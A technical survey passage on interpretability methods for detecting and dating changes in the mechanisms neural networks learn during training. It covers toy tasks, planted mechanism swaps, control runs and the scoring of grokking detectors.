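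The two strategies that matter here predict the next symbol from different counts. Suppose the sequence so far is 1 2 1 2 2 1 2 1. The unigram strategy counts four of each symbol and gives both a probability of 0.5. Because the last symbol is a 1, the bigram strategy counts only the symbols that followed earlier 1s, and all three were 2s. It adds one to each count to allow for transitions that have not yet appeared, so it gives 2 a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8.

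Edelman and colleagues dated the change by computing the KL divergence between the network's predictions and each strategy's throughout training. For two sets of predictions p and q, the KL divergence is the sum over symbols of p·log(p/q). In the example, the unigram prediction has a divergence of 0.22 from the bigram one. At first the network gave all symbols equal probability. Both divergences then fell, the unigram one much further, and the loss stayed at the unigram strategy's level for a long time. When the loss dropped sharply for a second time, the bigram divergence fell and the unigram divergence rose. The point where the two curves cross dates the transition.

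The divergence only compares outputs, so the evidence for the mechanism comes from the attention patterns. By the end of training, the first layer attends to the previous symbol, and the second layer attends to the symbols that came after earlier copies of the current one. This two-layer circuit is an induction head, which here collects statistics instead of copying a single symbol. Shortly before the second drop in the loss, the first layer begins to attend more to symbols an odd number of places back, although only the previous one is useful. A sensitive tool might detect this before the behaviour changes.

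The task is a fairly easy test for such tools because the loss curve already shows that something changed. Its main advantage is that the experimenter can remove the intermediate mechanism. When the training chains made counting symbols useless, the networks learned much faster and spent little time on the plateau. A tool that still reported a unigram (symbol-counting) phase in such a run would be giving a false positive.

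### Mixtures of Markov chains

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, changed one thing: they drew all training sequences from a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains over ten symbols. A network can now memorise the chains and work out which one it is looking at (retrieval), or it can ignore them and estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone (inference). Either approach can use single symbols or neighbouring pairs, which gives four algorithms:

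| Algorithm | How it predicts the next symbol |
|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | Averages the memorised chains, weighted by how well their typical symbol frequencies fit the sequence |
| Bigram retrieval | Averages the memorised chains, weighted by how well their transition probabilities fit the sequence |
| Unigram inference | Uses the symbol frequencies in the sequence |
| Bigram inference | Uses the transition frequencies in the sequence |

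In bigram retrieval, the weight of chain n is proportional to the product of its probabilities for every transition in the sequence, multiplied by how common the chain is in training.

Park and colleagues used two tests to identify which of the four algorithms a network was running. They shuffled the sequence, which keeps the symbol frequencies but destroys the transitions. If the predictions change a lot, the network relies on transitions. To detect retrieval, they ran the network on a chain it had not seen and compared its implied transition probabilities with those of the training chains and of an equally large set of random chains. The network's probabilities should be closer to the training chains if it is retrieving, and about equally far from both sets if it is not.

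A checkpoint may also lie between algorithms, so a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions was fitted to the network's predictions, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The fits were almost perfect. With 64 training chains, the weight moved from unigram inference to bigram inference, and after about 1,000 steps it began to drift slowly towards bigram retrieval. With 128 chains and a different way of encoding position, unigram retrieval came first and lasted a long time before either bigram algorithm took over.

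The loss curve stayed smooth through the switches between algorithms, because the algorithms perform similarly on the training chains. The switches were obvious only on new chains, where performance improved and later got worse again because bigram inference does well there and bigram retrieval does badly. Mixture weights fitted only on sequences from the training chains predicted these rises and falls, which is good evidence that the weights capture something real about the networks. Park and colleagues also report preliminary evidence from inside the networks. They could reconstruct the memorised chains from MLP neurons once a network had returned to bigram retrieval, but not while it was using bigram inference.

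The mixture is still fitted to outputs, and its weights depend on which candidate algorithms are included. Park and colleagues describe "at least" four algorithms, and a fifth that behaved like a blend of two others would appear as a mixture of those two. The weights could also be hard to estimate on familiar chains. The two bigram algorithms' predictions converge as a sequence gets longer, so they differ mainly at earlier positions.

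By changing the setup, testers can choose the sequence of algorithms a network learns. When Park and colleagues made the network's embeddings four times wider, bigram inference appeared only with 1,024 or more chains, 16 times as many as before. With two symbols instead of ten, it almost never appeared.

### In-context learning that fades

In the last task, in-context learning appears and later disappears. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on images of handwritten characters. The dataset had 12,800 character classes, each with 20 images and a fixed label. Each training sequence consisted of two labelled images followed by a query image for the model to label. One of the labelled images always came from the same class as the query.

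The network can solve this task by in-context learning (ICL), finding the matching image in the sequence and copying its label. It can also learn all the labels and recall the right one, which is in-weights learning (IWL). The networks ended up with a hybrid, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), in which the network uses what it has learned about the classes to choose between the two labels in the sequence, regardless of which image each label belongs to. CIWL needs the right label in the sequence but not the matching image.

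On ordinary sequences all three strategies give the same answer. Singh and colleagues therefore built four sets of altered sequences, which they call evaluators:

| Evaluator | Change to the sequence | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| ICL | The labels are replaced with 0 and 1 | Learning the pairing from the sequence |
| IWL | The query's class and label are both missing from the context | Recalling the label from the weights alone |
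| CIWL | The right label is present but attached to another class | Choosing among the labels present, using the weights |
| Flip | The two labels are swapped | Accuracy is 1 under ICL and 0 under CIWL |

Accuracy on the IWL evaluator hardly rose above chance, so the network never relied on its weights alone. Accuracy on the ICL evaluator rose, then fell as accuracy on the CIWL evaluator rose. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network could do both ICL and CIWL, and accuracy on the Flip evaluator fell from its peak to 0 as it shifted from ICL to CIWL.

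To find where in the network the change took place, they spliced checkpoints together. In one experiment, they replaced the second layer and output weights of every checkpoint in a run with those from the end of training. Apart from the initial flat period, the spliced networks behaved like the originals on all the evaluators, including during the ICL phase, so the final second layer can carry out the earlier strategy. In another, they combined the embedding and first layer from one checkpoint with the rest of the network from later checkpoints. The behaviour stayed almost constant, although the second layer continued to change.

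The switch happens in the first layer. During the ICL phase, its heads attend from each label to the image before it, so each label carries information about its image. The second layer uses this information to find the label whose image matches the query, and copies that label. Later, the first-layer heads attend from each label to itself instead, so each label carries information about itself. The second layer still copies the label that matches the query, but it now compares the query with each label's learned meaning.

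The shared layer also helps to explain why ICL appears at all. A new network trained on sequences that only ICL can solve made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer and output weights from the end of a normal run. Weights from networks trained only on CIWL also worked, but only if taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training.

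They reduced the dynamics to a small model with four vectors. The vector a stands for the first-layer part of ICL, d for the first-layer part of CIWL, and b and c for the shared second layer. Training minimises

(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

where the starred vectors are the target values, and the product ⊗ means that a mechanism works only when all three of its parts are right. The constant μ leaves a residual loss for ICL, so only CIWL can bring the total to zero. The last term penalises having both a and d. Because d has 160 entries and a only 20, CIWL forms more slowly. In the simulation a nearly reached its target and then fell back to zero as d grew. For testing tools this model is attractive, since each mechanism's strength can be read directly from the vectors.

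The model also implies that ICL should persist if nothing makes it worse than CIWL in the long run. This led Singh and colleagues to a comparison run without the transition, in which they made the query identical to its matching image in the sequence. The change made matching easier, and ICL persisted.

### What a tool that reads one layer would find

Whether a tool detects the switch from ICL to CIWL can depend as much on the inputs as on the layer it examines. Based on the splicing result, a comparison of only what the second layer's weights do should find almost no change between the two phases. That layer's attention patterns might not reveal the switch either. On ordinary training sequences, the label attached to the matching image is also the label the network has learned for the class, so the heads should attend to the same place before and after the switch. On Flip sequences the two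 labels differ, and Singh and colleagues saw the heads' attention move from one to the other.

A tool that reads only the first layer should detect the change. For example, a probe for the preceding image's class at each label's position should become less accurate during the switch. But its user might conclude that training had rebuilt the whole circuit, when it had reused half of it.

In the Markov-chain task, Edelman and colleagues warn that second-layer attention can look very different from its final form even when the second layer's weights are already close to their final values, because the first layer supplies its input. A researcher who looked only at those attention patterns could attribute the change to the wrong layer. Splicing avoids this mistake because it tests each layer's weights separately, but it requires saved checkpoints and a way to tell the strategies apart by their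 outputs.

### How certain the labels are

Networks can learn more than one form of the Fourier algorithm for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One was standard, and the other had constant attention, so it could not multiply its inputs in the attention layer. Both placed the numbers on circles. The standard transformer added the angles, as Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. The constant-attention transformer used a different method, which they call Pizza.

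On a 12-hour clock face, 10 + 3 and 5 + 8 both make 1. The midpoint between 10 and 3 and the midpoint between 5 and 8 lie on one straight line through the centre, and so do the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 1. Each answer has its own line, so the network can average the two positions and find which line the midpoint is closest to. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet. The networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

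The two algorithms give the right answer c in the same way but with different confidence:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Under Pizza, the score of the right answer depends on the distance between a and b. Zhong and colleagues measured this with distance irrelevance, which is low if the distance explains most of the variation in the scores. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the standard one. They also measured how similarly the output responds to the two numbers' embeddings, since under Pizza it must respond to both in the same way. The average similarity was 99% for the first network and 33% for the second.

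For the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each circle, but the Clock formula still explained 75%. Explaining 75% of the variance is therefore not enough to show that a network uses the corresponding algorithm.

Small changes in width, attention strength or random starting weights were enough to switch a network between the Clock and Pizza algorithms, and some networks ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel. If a testbed labels its late checkpoints "Fourier" and a network moves from Pizza to Clock during training, a tool that correctly reports the change would be marked as raising a false alarm. A measure that only follows the key frequencies might not detect the change, since both algorithms use the same circles.

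Even well-understood weights can have more than one correct description, such as trigonometry or a lookup table with errors. He, Wang and colleagues showed that each neuron in their network computes cosines with a factor like the one in Pizza. They also proved, for an idealised version, that a large and evenly spread set of such neurons adds up to something close to a lookup table, with a peak at x + y and two peaks half as high at 2x and 2y. For 3 + 7, the main peak is at 10 and the smaller ones are at 6 and 14.

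In the XOR networks described earlier, Méloux and colleagues found many circuits and several algorithms that fit one network. They also found that a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network's activations. This ambiguity could mislead tools that follow training. Suppose ten circuits explain a network equally well at every checkpoint and a discovery method returns one of them each time. It might return one circuit at step 5,000 and another at step 6,000, and the user would wrongly conclude that the mechanism had changed.

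Researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the candidate mechanism first and then measuring it at every checkpoint, as with restricted loss. This removes the arbitrary choice between checkpoints, but the candidate may still be only one of several. The labels are most reliable where the rival mechanisms give different answers on some inputs. ICL and CIWL give opposite answers on the Flip evaluator, and the unigram and bigram strategies assign different probabilities to most sequences. Clock and Pizza both give the right sum, so telling them apart depends on finer measurements. Even a reliable label for a strategy does not identify the circuit that implements it, since many different circuits could count bigrams. Méloux and colleagues refer to a framework under which an explanation must pass several complementary tests. Of these four tasks, the fading-ICL task comes closest to meeting that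 standard, because the results from its evaluators, attention patterns and splicing all agree.

### Why a gradual change has no single date

Researchers often date grokking by when a metric reaches a cutoff. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) use the first step at which test accuracy reaches 99%. They trained the same two-layer network on addition modulo 97 from five random seeds. Four runs reached the cutoff, at steps 22,000, 28,000, 34,000 and 212,000, and the other did not reach it within 400,000 steps.

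The cutoff strongly affects the result. In the run that the paper shows in full, test accuracy levelled off at about 99.35%, so with a cutoff of 99.5% the same network would count as never having grokked. The paper gives step 33,000 in one place and 34,000 in another for what appears to be the same run, probably because the accuracy checks came at different intervals.

More precise measurement would not give such a transition a single date, because the two mechanisms overlap. At least three dates are reasonable: when the new mechanism first becomes measurable, when it starts to determine most of the answers, and when the old one is gone. For grokking, these correspond roughly to the start of circuit formation, the jump in test accuracy and the end of cleanup. In the fading-ICL task, the two strategies coexist for about 17 million sequences. Even the midpoint of that period depends on the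 scale, falling at 11.5 million sequences on a linear axis and about 7.7 million on the logarithmic axis that researchers often use to plot training.

The parts of a mechanism can also form at different times. The second-layer heads that CIWL relies on formed before the network used CIWL for most of its answers, and they already did much the same job during the ICL phase. Dating the CIWL circuit by its first component would therefore give it an earlier date than the CIWL strategy itself.

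Anyone scoring detectors on grokking runs therefore has to choose which of these events counts. Park and colleagues' mixture weights partly avoid this problem by giving each checkpoint proportions instead of a label. But a checkpoint with a weight of 0.5 for each of two algorithms might contain two complete circuits whose outputs the network averages, or one half-built circuit that happens to produce similar predictions. The outputs alone can't distinguish these cases, and a tool that looks inside the network could reasonably report either a finished transition or none.

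## Planted changes, control runs and how a detector is scored

In the toy tasks, researchers find out afterwards when the mechanism changed, and their answer depends on what they measure. They can avoid part of this problem with a planted swap, in which they choose the network's starting and final mechanisms and when the change begins. Three published experiments come close to this. One alters the training data, one overrides part of the network during training, and one adds a penalty that holds one structure back.

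### Removing a cue from the data

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) planted a shortcut in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as planes and cats. They added a 3 × 3 box whose position depended on the class, so a network could classify a picture by recognising the object or by locating the box. Networks tend to use the easier method, which here is locating the box. The researchers trained networks on data in which 60 to 90% of the pictures had a box, then continued training them on 2,500 pictures without one.

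This looks like a planted swap from box to object with a known date. To check whether the swap had happened, they tested the networks on four altered versions of the test pictures. In one version they kept the box but replaced the picture behind it with one from another class, and counted how often the network still named the class that the box stood for. A network that ignores the box should do so about 10% of the time. The figures below are for networks that first saw boxes on 60% of their pictures:

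| Further training | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Right box, wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

Ordinary further training did not produce the swap. The networks classified most pictures without a box correctly, but still relied on the box whenever there was one. A tester who labelled such a run "box to object" would mark a tool as wrong for correctly reporting no change.

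The method in the last row did produce the swap. It relies on mode connectivity, which concerns the loss along a path between two trained networks. Two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂ are linearly connected if the loss stays low at every point (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ on the straight line between them. A rise in the loss along the line is called a barrier. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks use different mechanisms if a barrier remains between them however the neurons are reordered without changing the function. Further training at a large learning rate created a barrier, and those networks ignored the box. Lubana and colleagues' new method creates a barrier on purpose by raising the loss between the old and new weights up to a fixed ceiling. It also moves the network's average representations of each class with and without the box closer together. The method was less successful on CIFAR-100,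 which has a hundred classes. After pretraining with boxes on 90% of the pictures, the network still followed the box 46% of the time.

A barrier is evidence that two networks use different mechanisms, but its absence doesn't show that they use the same one. For example, no barrier separates any two solutions of a linear regression, even if their mechanisms differ. The experiment also defines "mechanism" too coarsely for tracking algorithms. Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same alterations of the input leave both unaffected. A network that sorts a list and one that counts duplicates would count as similar, because they give the same answer to every list, altered or not. A cue swap can therefore test whether a tool detects that a network has started to use different information, but not whether it detects a new algorithm for the same information.

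### Supplying part of a circuit

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened in the network itself. They used the same kind of transformer and image sequences as the fading-ICL task, but gave the images random labels in every sequence, so only in-context learning could solve the task. Accuracy stayed at 50% at first because the network guessed between the two labels it had seen. The loss then dropped suddenly as induction heads formed.

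To find out which parts caused the sudden drop, they clamped chosen activations to the values that a working circuit would produce, from the first training step on, and let gradient descent train everything else. To see why this is informative, suppose a circuit works only as a product of three parts, a·b·c, and all three start near zero. The gradient for each part is proportional to the product of the other two, so the parts barely change at first, then all three grow together and the loss falls abruptly. If b and c are clamped to their final values, a approaches its final value smoothly.

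The transformer behaved in much the same way. Without clamping, the drop took about 200,000 iterations. Supplying the correct attention pattern in the first layer made little difference, but supplying everything the first layer computes shortened the drop to about 75,000. Supplying the whole matching operation, which finds the label that belongs to the query, made the loss fall smoothly. Supplying the copying operation instead left a short plateau and a drop of about 50,000 iterations. The researchers concluded that the first layer, the matching and the copying interact.

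Clamping gives a tester a component that is present from step 0, so a tool that looks for this component should report it from the first checkpoint. Clamping also changes when the rest of the circuit forms. The data can also change this timing. More image classes delayed the drop by slowing the matching, and more labels delayed it by slowing the copying. But clamping does not replace one mechanism with another, and the clamped layer is a poor place to test a tool because its activations come from the experimenter and not from training.

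In the same experiment, removing any one second-layer head barely changed accuracy. Removing even the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the other heads made up for its loss, although the model could reach 98% when that head was the only one left. A tool that deletes one head at a time to see what matters could therefore miss a change in which one head takes over another's function.

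### Holding a structure back

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a much more realistic model that learns language by filling in missing words. Some of its attention heads learn to attend from a word to its grammatical neighbours, for example from a verb to its object. In three ordinary runs, this pattern appeared abruptly, and the model's scores on a grammar test rose soon afterwards. Both changes happened during a steep fall in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000.

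They then added a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the attention from words to their grammatical neighbours. With λ = 0.001 throughout training, the pattern never clearly appeared. After 100,000 steps the model scored 0.67 on the grammar test, compared with 0.74 for ordinary training. In other runs they set λ to 0 at a chosen step, which might be a way to control when the pattern appears.

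In practice, the pattern's onset did not track when the penalty was lifted. Brief suppression made the pattern appear earlier and more strongly than in an ordinary run. Longer suppression delayed and weakened it, and long enough suppression prevented it entirely. This is probably because a suppressed model learns another strategy at around step 6,000 and does not return to the first. Lifting the penalty during that change produced the worst models. Testers who use this method therefore need to measure the onset in every run instead of inferring it from the schedule.

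Chen and colleagues dated an onset in a measure f, such as the accuracy with which attention patterns identify grammatical links, with the formula

break(f, Δ) = the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The formula finds the sharpest upward bend in the curve. If a measure is 20%, 20%, 50% and 50% at steps 10,000 to 40,000 and Δ is 10,000 steps, the bend is 30 points at step 20,000 and −30 at step 30,000. The formula therefore picks 20,000, the start of the rise. Because a maximum always exists, it also returns a step for a curve on which nothing happens. Chen and colleagues sensibly left both onsets unmarked for the permanently suppressed model, but an automatic detector needs a rule for doing so.

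### A planted swap from sorting to counting

No published testbed appears to fix the starting mechanism, the final mechanism and when the change happens, and then score probes, feature dictionaries and similarity measures on the result. SIIT, which trains a network so that chosen components follow a chosen program, could be used to build one. The design below is an illustration with invented numbers.

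The design reuses the list task, and the tester writes one program that solves it by sorting and one that solves it by counting. The sorting program's intermediate result is the sorted list, and the counting program's is the number of smaller entries for each entry. The tester assigns both results to the same layer. SIIT trains the network to implement the sorting program until step 10,000 and the counting program after that. The task, the data and the correct answers stay the same.

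Only an intervention can distinguish the two mechanisms. Suppose the network processes the list 3, 1, 2, and the tester replaces the third entry of its intermediate result with the third entry from a run on 1, 2, 2:

| | Sorting | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate result for 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Intermediate result for 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1 |
| First result with the third entry replaced | 1, 2, 2 | 2, 0, 1 |
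| Answer after the replacement | no | yes |

The sorter now reads a 2 where it should read a 3, while the counter still counts no repeats. At every checkpoint, the tester makes many replacements for which the programs give different answers and records how often the network's answer matches the sorter's. Suppose this share falls below 90% at step 10,600 and below 10% at step 13,200. The transition then took place between these two steps, although its cause occurred at step 10,000. A tool that reported a change at step 10,100 would have been reacting to the new training target, since the network was still sorting.

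Accuracy might drop during the changeover, which would make the transition visible from the loss curve alone. To avoid this, the tester could phase in the second program gradually and discard runs in which accuracy falls below, say, 99%. Training might also fail, as it often does with SIIT. A leftover copy of the sorted list might survive without affecting the output, in which case SIIT would not penalise it but a probe would still find it. Tools that work by replacing activations may also have an unfair advantage, as ACDC may on InterpBench, because the label relies on the same operation.

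### Runs in which nothing changes

Testers need control runs, in which they know that the mechanism does not change, because swaps alone cannot show how often a tool raises a false alarm.

The simplest control run continues with the sorting program until step 20,000. Its weights still change at every step, so it shows how a tool reacts to ordinary drift. In a stricter control, the tester imitates the disturbance of the swap at step 10,000 by switching to a rewritten program with the same intermediate results, and by restarting the optimiser if the real swap does so. A tool that reports a change here is reacting to the interruption. Some toy tasks have natural controls, such as the version of the fading in-context learning task in which the ability persists.

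A second control compares two networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. If both were trained with SIIT to follow the sorting program with the same assignment, they share a mechanism, at least at the level of whole layers, but their activations may still look very different. If a similarity measure places these two sorters further apart than a sorter and a counter, it is mostly measuring the effect of the seed.

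Changing the seed is a poor control when the seed also affects the mechanism. In modular addition, the seed determines which frequencies the network uses and can determine whether it learns the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Sparse autoencoders have their own seeds too, and *Position* cites evidence that autoencoders trained from different seeds can learn different features. Testers should therefore first train two autoencoders with different seeds on the same checkpoint. Any difference between them is a false alarm, because the network has not changed.

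### The rotation control

The third control changes the activations as much as possible while leaving the computation unchanged. Let x be a layer's activations, and suppose the next layer computes Wx. The tester multiplies x by a rotation matrix R and replaces W with WRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. The next layer then computes WRᵀRx = Wx, as before.

For example, if two activations are x = (1, 0) and the next layer reads them with weights (3, 1), the result is 3. A quarter turn changes x to (0, 1) and the weights to (−1, 3), and the result is still 3. In a transformer, the tester has to rotate everything that layers write to the residual stream and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads from it. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations before each layer, needs further adjustment.

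Every alarm on this control is false, and whether a tool raises one follows from what it compares:

| Tool | False alarm on the rotation? |
|---|---|
| Probe trained at one checkpoint and reused at the next | Yes, because it reads the old direction |
| Probe retrained at each checkpoint | No |
| Sparse autoencoder trained once and reused | Yes, because it can't rebuild the rotated activations |
| Two autoencoders, features matched by direction | Yes |
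| Two autoencoders, features matched by the inputs that activate them | No, apart from differences due to their seeds |
| Crosscoder, comparing the lengths of a feature's two directions | No |
| Crosscoder, comparing the angle between them | Yes |
| CKA, Procrustes distance, linear regression | No |
| Correlation of individual neurons | Yes |
| Splicing layers from the two checkpoints | Yes |
| Loss on the straight line between the weights | Yes |
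| Accuracy, loss or output probabilities | No |

CKA passes the rotation control because it uses only the inner products between the activations for different inputs, which a rotation preserves. The Procrustes distance also passes, because it corrects for rotations. A crosscoder can give each feature a second direction that is a rotated copy of the first, with the same length, so no feature seems to appear or disappear. But after a quarter turn the angle between the two directions could be as large as 90 degrees, which would mislead a researcher who took a large angle as a sign of a new feature.

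Splicing's failure is more surprising, because splicing gave the clearest evidence in the fading-ICL task. Applying the old weights (3, 1) to the rotated activations (0, 1) gives 1 instead of 3. Linear connectivity fails similarly. Halfway between the two networks, the activations are (0.5, 0.5) and the weights are (1, 2), so the result is 1.5 and the loss would rise, even though both networks compute the same thing. Lubana and colleagues correct for reordered neurons but not for rotations, which they consider unlikely to matter for networks that ordinary training produces.

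They may be right, as training does not rotate a whole layer in one step. The control tests only one harmless change, so a tool that passes it can still raise false alarms on slower, less regular drift. If a tool fails the control, its alarms can't count as evidence of a new mechanism until someone has ruled out a change of coordinates.

### Scoring a detector of grokking

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) report their detector's false-alarm rate and lead time together, which makes the study a useful example of how to score one. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 for up to 6,000 steps, with different amounts of weight decay. The detector uses only the models' outputs. Every second step, it records the log-probability of the right answer for 100 fixed training examples and summarises these values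 by 19 quantiles. For each window of 500 steps, it fits a linear rule that predicts the next summaries from the preceding ones. The residual is the rule's error as a fraction of the size of the data. A high residual means the outputs are changing in a way a linear rule can't predict.

The detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. The final test used 17 runs, of which 5 grokked and 12 did not, and counted an alarm as correct if it came before the onset of grokking in a run that grokked. Looser and stricter rules show the trade-off:

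| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times the baseline once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Above 10 times, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Above 20 times once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

With the main rule, four of ten alarms were correct. Runs with an alarm thus had a 40% chance of grokking, compared with 29% for all runs (5 of 17). On an earlier set of seeds, the same rule raised no alarms.

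A detector's lead time means little without its false-alarm rate. Runs with a weight decay of 1 grokked at step 3,398 on average. A detector that fired at step 500 in every run would detect grokking in all of these runs about 2,900 steps early on average, but it would also raise a false alarm in every run that did not grok.

Twelve control runs give only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. For 6 false alarms in 12 runs, the exact 95% interval for the true rate is about 21 to 79%. For 4 detections in 5 runs, the interval for the detection rate is about 28 to 99%. Even with no false alarms in 12 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 22% at one-sided 95% confidence, because a detector with that rate would raise no alarms in 12 runs about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Getting this limit below 5% would take 59 runs without a false alarm. Each InterpBench model took one to eight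 hours to train, so at that pace the controls alone would need 59 to 472 hours of computing. All 17 test runs also came from only four seeds, so they may be less independent than these calculations assume.

### What the 99% label leaves out

Wang and colleagues date the onset of grokking by behaviour, as the first step at which test accuracy reaches 99%. In the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied, the Fourier circuit formed well before test accuracy jumped. An alarm 1,068 steps before the 99% mark could therefore still come after the circuit had formed.

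The label may also be wrong for some of the control runs. Without weight decay, some seeds did not generalise until after step 500,000, so "did not grok" means only "did not grok within 6,000 steps". The residual reached its highest values in the runs without weight decay. Some alarms in these runs may reflect a real internal change that had not yet affected test accuracy, and a label based on accuracy cannot separate them from false alarms. A version of the detector that used hidden activations instead of outputs never fired on the four grokking runs it was tested on. The paper attributes this to its setup, which works best for single numbers.

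Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, instead compared the timing of a change with the formation of the mechanism itself. They used 500 checkpoints of the modular-addition transformer whose five frequencies are already known, and tracked the circuit's formation by how much of the variation in the network's output these frequencies explain. They also measured the distortion in how the MLP layer processes numbers on each circle, where 0 is the ideal. The median distortion fell from 0.94 at the start to 0.39, mostly before the main rise in explained variation. This is the right comparison, but it covers only one training run, and it has no alarm rule from which to compute a false-alarm rate.

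### Simple competitors

A detector should also beat a trivial one. On a pool of 22 runs, Wang and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well several quantities rank grokking runs above the others. The total size of the weights scored 0.98, while the residual's highest value in each run scored 0.41, below chance. With their alarm-based scoring on the 17 test runs, the residual scored 0.93, so the result depends heavily on how each run is reduced to a single number.

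Weight size predicted which runs would grok but not when. With both thresholds set to give 50% false alarms on the earlier seeds, the residual detected 75% of the grokking test runs, with a median lead of about 270 steps, while weight size detected none.

The same problem arises with the local learning coefficient, which estimates a network's effective complexity from how the loss behaves around its current weights. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Dead-Direction Signatures*, tested it on 14 small regression problems for which a formula gives the correct value. The estimates ranked the problems with a correlation of 0.98. But multiplying the width of the hidden layer by the rank of the true solution gave a correlation of 0.99, so they treat the correlation as a minimum check. A test of change detectors needs a similarly simple baseline, such as the distance the weights moved between two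 checkpoints.

### Known skills without known dates

Some tests have correct labels for what a network learns but not for when it learns it. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to add three-digit numbers. In 457 + 268 = 725, the 2 and the 7 each need a carried 1 and the 5 does not. The correct label is known for every output digit, so a method can be scored on how well it groups the digits that need a carry.

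Their method, POLCA, starts from the fact that one training step changes an example's loss by roughly the gradient times the movement of the weights. It splits that movement into separate directions. For a direction b, an example x and weights that move from θₜ to θₜ₊₁, the contribution is

⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these contributions gives each example one loss curve per direction. An example's total loss can look smooth even if its loss along one direction drops abruptly. POLCA uses directions in which the loss bends most sharply and then groups examples with similar curves.

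In the best group that POLCA found, 97.3% of the digits needed a carry, compared with 51.4% in the best group from ordinary loss curves. A carry into the tens place occurs for 45% of random digit pairs, so the ordinary curves did little better than chance. POLCA forms groups separately for each direction, which gives it more chances to find one very pure group. Still, a group along its second direction was already 90% carries, so the result is probably not just luck.

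The evidence on dates is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues locate bends with the formula that Chen and colleagues used, and count a group as a hidden breakthrough if its average bend comes after step 1,000, when the overall loss has flattened. By this measure, 35.5% of POLCA's groups were hidden breakthroughs, compared with none of the groups from ordinary loss curves. But the formula returns a date for any curve, and 90% of the 10,000 training steps come after step 1,000, so a noisy, flat curve would usually qualify.

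A planted onset would test the breakthrough dates directly. The tester could train the model only on sums without carries until step 2,000, then add sums with carries. No group of carry digits should show a breakthrough before that step, and a control run that never includes carries should show none.

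## Probes tested on models with a known starting mechanism

Researchers can also start with a network whose mechanism is known, train it further, and check which tools still find the old mechanism. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran the fullest test of this kind in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished network on a smaller dataset, usually at a much lower learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update). They studied whether fine-tuning replaces what a network can already do or only changes how the network uses it.

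Suppose a network computes f(x) before fine-tuning and g(f(x)) afterwards, where g is a small change in a few components. Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper. If fine-tuning only added a wrapper, removing it should restore f.

### Two networks that count letters

They used Tracr to compile one network that counted the letter "a" in a string, then trained it to count "b" instead. They built some of the training strings so that the number of b's exceeded the number of a's by a fixed amount. On those strings, the network can get every answer right by adding that amount to its count of a's.

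Strings without the correlation show whether a model uses the shortcut. If the planted difference is one, counting the b's and taking the shortcut both give 5 for a string with 4 a's and 5 b's. For a string with 4 a's and 9 b's, counting gives 9 and the shortcut gives 5.

Compiled weights are so sparse that training on them is unstable, and adaptive optimisers made the instability worse. Jain and colleagues therefore added a little random noise to the weights and avoided those optimisers.

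They trained the other network, a small transformer with six blocks and about three million weights, from scratch on strings generated by a grammar, a set of rules that expand symbols into longer strings. Tokens at the start of each string named the task, such as counting the a's in the last 40 positions. After 200,000 steps, they fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count only b's, with a planted difference of one. Its starting mechanism is less certain than the compiled network's, because the researchers knew what it could do but had not written its circuit.

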